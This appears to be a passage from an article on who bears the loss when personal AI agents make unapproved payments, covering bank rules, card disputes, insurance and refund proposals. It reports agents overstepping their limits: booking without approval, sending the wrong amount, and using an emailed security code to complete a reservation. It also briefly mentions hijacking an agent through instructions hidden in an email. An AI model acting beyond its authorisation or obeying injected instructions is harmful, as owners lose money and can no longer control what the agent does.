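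Now suppose she gives her agent the password and asks it to pay a $90 electricity bill, and it sends $900. She would probably lose a claim against the bank. The bank could say that she made the transfer herself, using a tool, or it could treat the agent's provider as the person to whom she gave access. Arguing that the exception doesn't apply because software isn't a person wouldn't help her, because the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires "a person other than the consumer". The electricity company may well return the $810 or credit it to her next bill, though.

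The customer has a better case if a criminal hijacked the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in an email. The criminal is a person, had no authority and never received the password from her. The bank would reply that the transfer came through an agent she had given access to. Regulators have said that a customer keeps her protection if a fraudster tricks her into revealing her password, but they were considering tricks played on people. A court would have to decide whether the same applies when the fraudster manipulates her software.

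Because of this exception, an owner should change the password after an agent's first bad transfer and tell the bank in writing that the agent no longer has permission. The notice should protect her if the agent's provider still has a working login and uses it again.

### Disputing a $200 fee

Suppose Instinct books a table without its American owner's approval, as it did for Jason Yeh, and the owner wants to recover the $200 cancellation fee.

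The restaurant is the best place to start, because it can waive the fee and may want to keep her as a customer. If it refuses, her options depend on how she paid.

Federal law caps a credit card owner's loss from unauthorised use at $50, but use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its card to buy fuel for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. The company had to pay because the sellers had good reason to think he was allowed to use the card. An owner who gives her agent a card for some purchases is in a similar position, since the restaurant saw an ordinary booking with her name and card number.

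The agent may even have passed a security check for the user. Captain Compliance reports that one tester, Anita Kirkovska, was worried when Instinct took a sign-up code from her email to complete a Resy reservation. Banks and websites send such codes to confirm that the real customer is present. When an agent uses one, it will look from the business's records as if the customer approved the booking.

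She can also dispute the charge as a billing error by writing to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. Billing errors include charges for services that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The restaurant would answer that it held the table and charged what its policy allowed. Her strongest argument is that the restaurant didn't properly disclose the policy when it took the booking. If the fee was on the page and the agent ignored it, the restaurant did nothing wrong.

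| How she paid | Main protection | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | $50 cap on unauthorised use, and the right to dispute billing errors | She gave the agent her card |
| Debit card | Regulation E | She gave the agent her card |
| One-time card through Muse | The protections of the payment method behind it, plus purchase insurance | The insurance is for purchases, and this is a fee |

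Muse can pay through Link, a checkout service from the payments company Stripe, which creates a new card number for each transaction. PPC Land reports that the purchases can come with insurance for lost or damaged items, price drops and returns. Link's help page lists limits of £250 to £1,000 per claim, depending on the type. These limits may not apply to American customers, since they are in pounds and the page carries a notice that the feature isn't available in the reader's region. A cancellation fee doesn't fit any of the listed claim types.

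Muse might not ask for approval before making a restaurant reservation, because its approval step is for purchases and the booking is free until a fee is charged later. If Muse did ask and its owner tapped "Allow", the record would leave her with almost no case. If the log shows no approval, she has good evidence against Meta, but little against a restaurant that knew nothing about the log.

Winning a card dispute returns the money but doesn't settle whether she owed it. The restaurant could still pursue her for the $200 or, more likely, refuse her next booking. Her remaining option is to ask Spear Street for a refund. A company that wants to impress investors might well pay $200 to keep a customer happy, but she can't count on it.

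No court appears to have published a judgment on whether a provider must pay for a personal agent's unapproved act, and no provider appears to have announced a settlement of such a claim. Few people would hire a lawyer over a $200 loss, and many American consumer contracts require private arbitration. Providers may also be quietly refunding people. The first published judgment will probably involve a much larger loss, so it may offer little guidance on small ones.

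### What insurers cover

Li, an actuary, thinks the legal principle is clearer than the price of insuring against liability. An insurer needs to estimate how often agents cause losses and how large those losses are, and both are difficult to estimate from sparse records.

Instinct's spending figures and a handful of complaints could fit a failure rate anywhere from one purchase in 500,000 to one in 5,000, depending on how many unhappy owners complain. If an owner's agent makes 500 purchases a year and each failure costs $200, her expected loss is 20 cents a year at the lower rate and $20 at the higher one. An insurer that charged her $5 a year could make a profit at the lower rate but would lose money on average at the higher one.

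Insurers also prefer losses that don't all happen at once. House fires are mostly independent, but a faulty update can reach every copy of an agent on the same day. Radar Digital reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first six weeks. If a bad update cost 1% of them $200 each, the losses would total more than $20 million.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in businesses' general liability policies. Other companies sell cover for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering businesses insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, against losses from AI tools that perform badly. A small company that uses an agent should check whether its policy has one of these exclusions.

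These products do little for households. A typical American home policy covers the owner's liability for injuring someone or damaging their property, which could matter if an agent sends a stranger to the wrong house and a fight follows. It usually doesn't cover money lost through a bad deal, and coverage for defamation is often an optional extra. Travel insurance pays when a trip is cancelled for a reason listed in the policy, such as illness, and a mistaken click by an assistant is unlikely to be listed.

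### Proposals for sharing the loss

Vogel proposes that companies decide before launch who will investigate an assistant's unauthorised acts, who can stop the assistant and how users will get their money back. "If an assistant wrongly cancels your flight, the remedy must be clear," she writes. She also wants independent testers to keep checking that assistants ask before acting and fully disconnect when an owner revokes access. Companies, she adds, should report failures as airlines report near misses.

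Clear remedies would help most with the small financial losses that negligence and product liability don't cover. They would also give providers a reason to prevent mistakes, which is useful because a provider can fix a faulty booking tool for everyone, while each owner can only be more careful with her own. The difficulty is deciding whether an agent acted wrongly. An owner who regrets cancelling a trip could blame her agent, and the provider would need a full record of her instructions to show otherwise. Keeping such records creates a privacy risk, because they would contain much of what she had told the agent.

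A legislature could instead copy the credit card rule and make the owner bear the first $50 of an unapproved act, with the provider paying the rest. That would be simple for a cancelled flight, but much less so if the agent paid $43,000 for a car she had told it to buy for $40,000, since she might keep the car and ask the provider for $2,950. Providers would raise prices to cover the cost, and a free project such as OpenClaw couldn't pay.

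Refund duties might also lead providers to ask for approval far more often. Shopify already requires agents that buy on people's behalf to include human review. But Meta's executives worry that people who see too many requests approve them by reflex, and each approval gives the provider evidence that the owner agreed. Refund duties could then leave owners with the same losses and a weaker claim against the provider.
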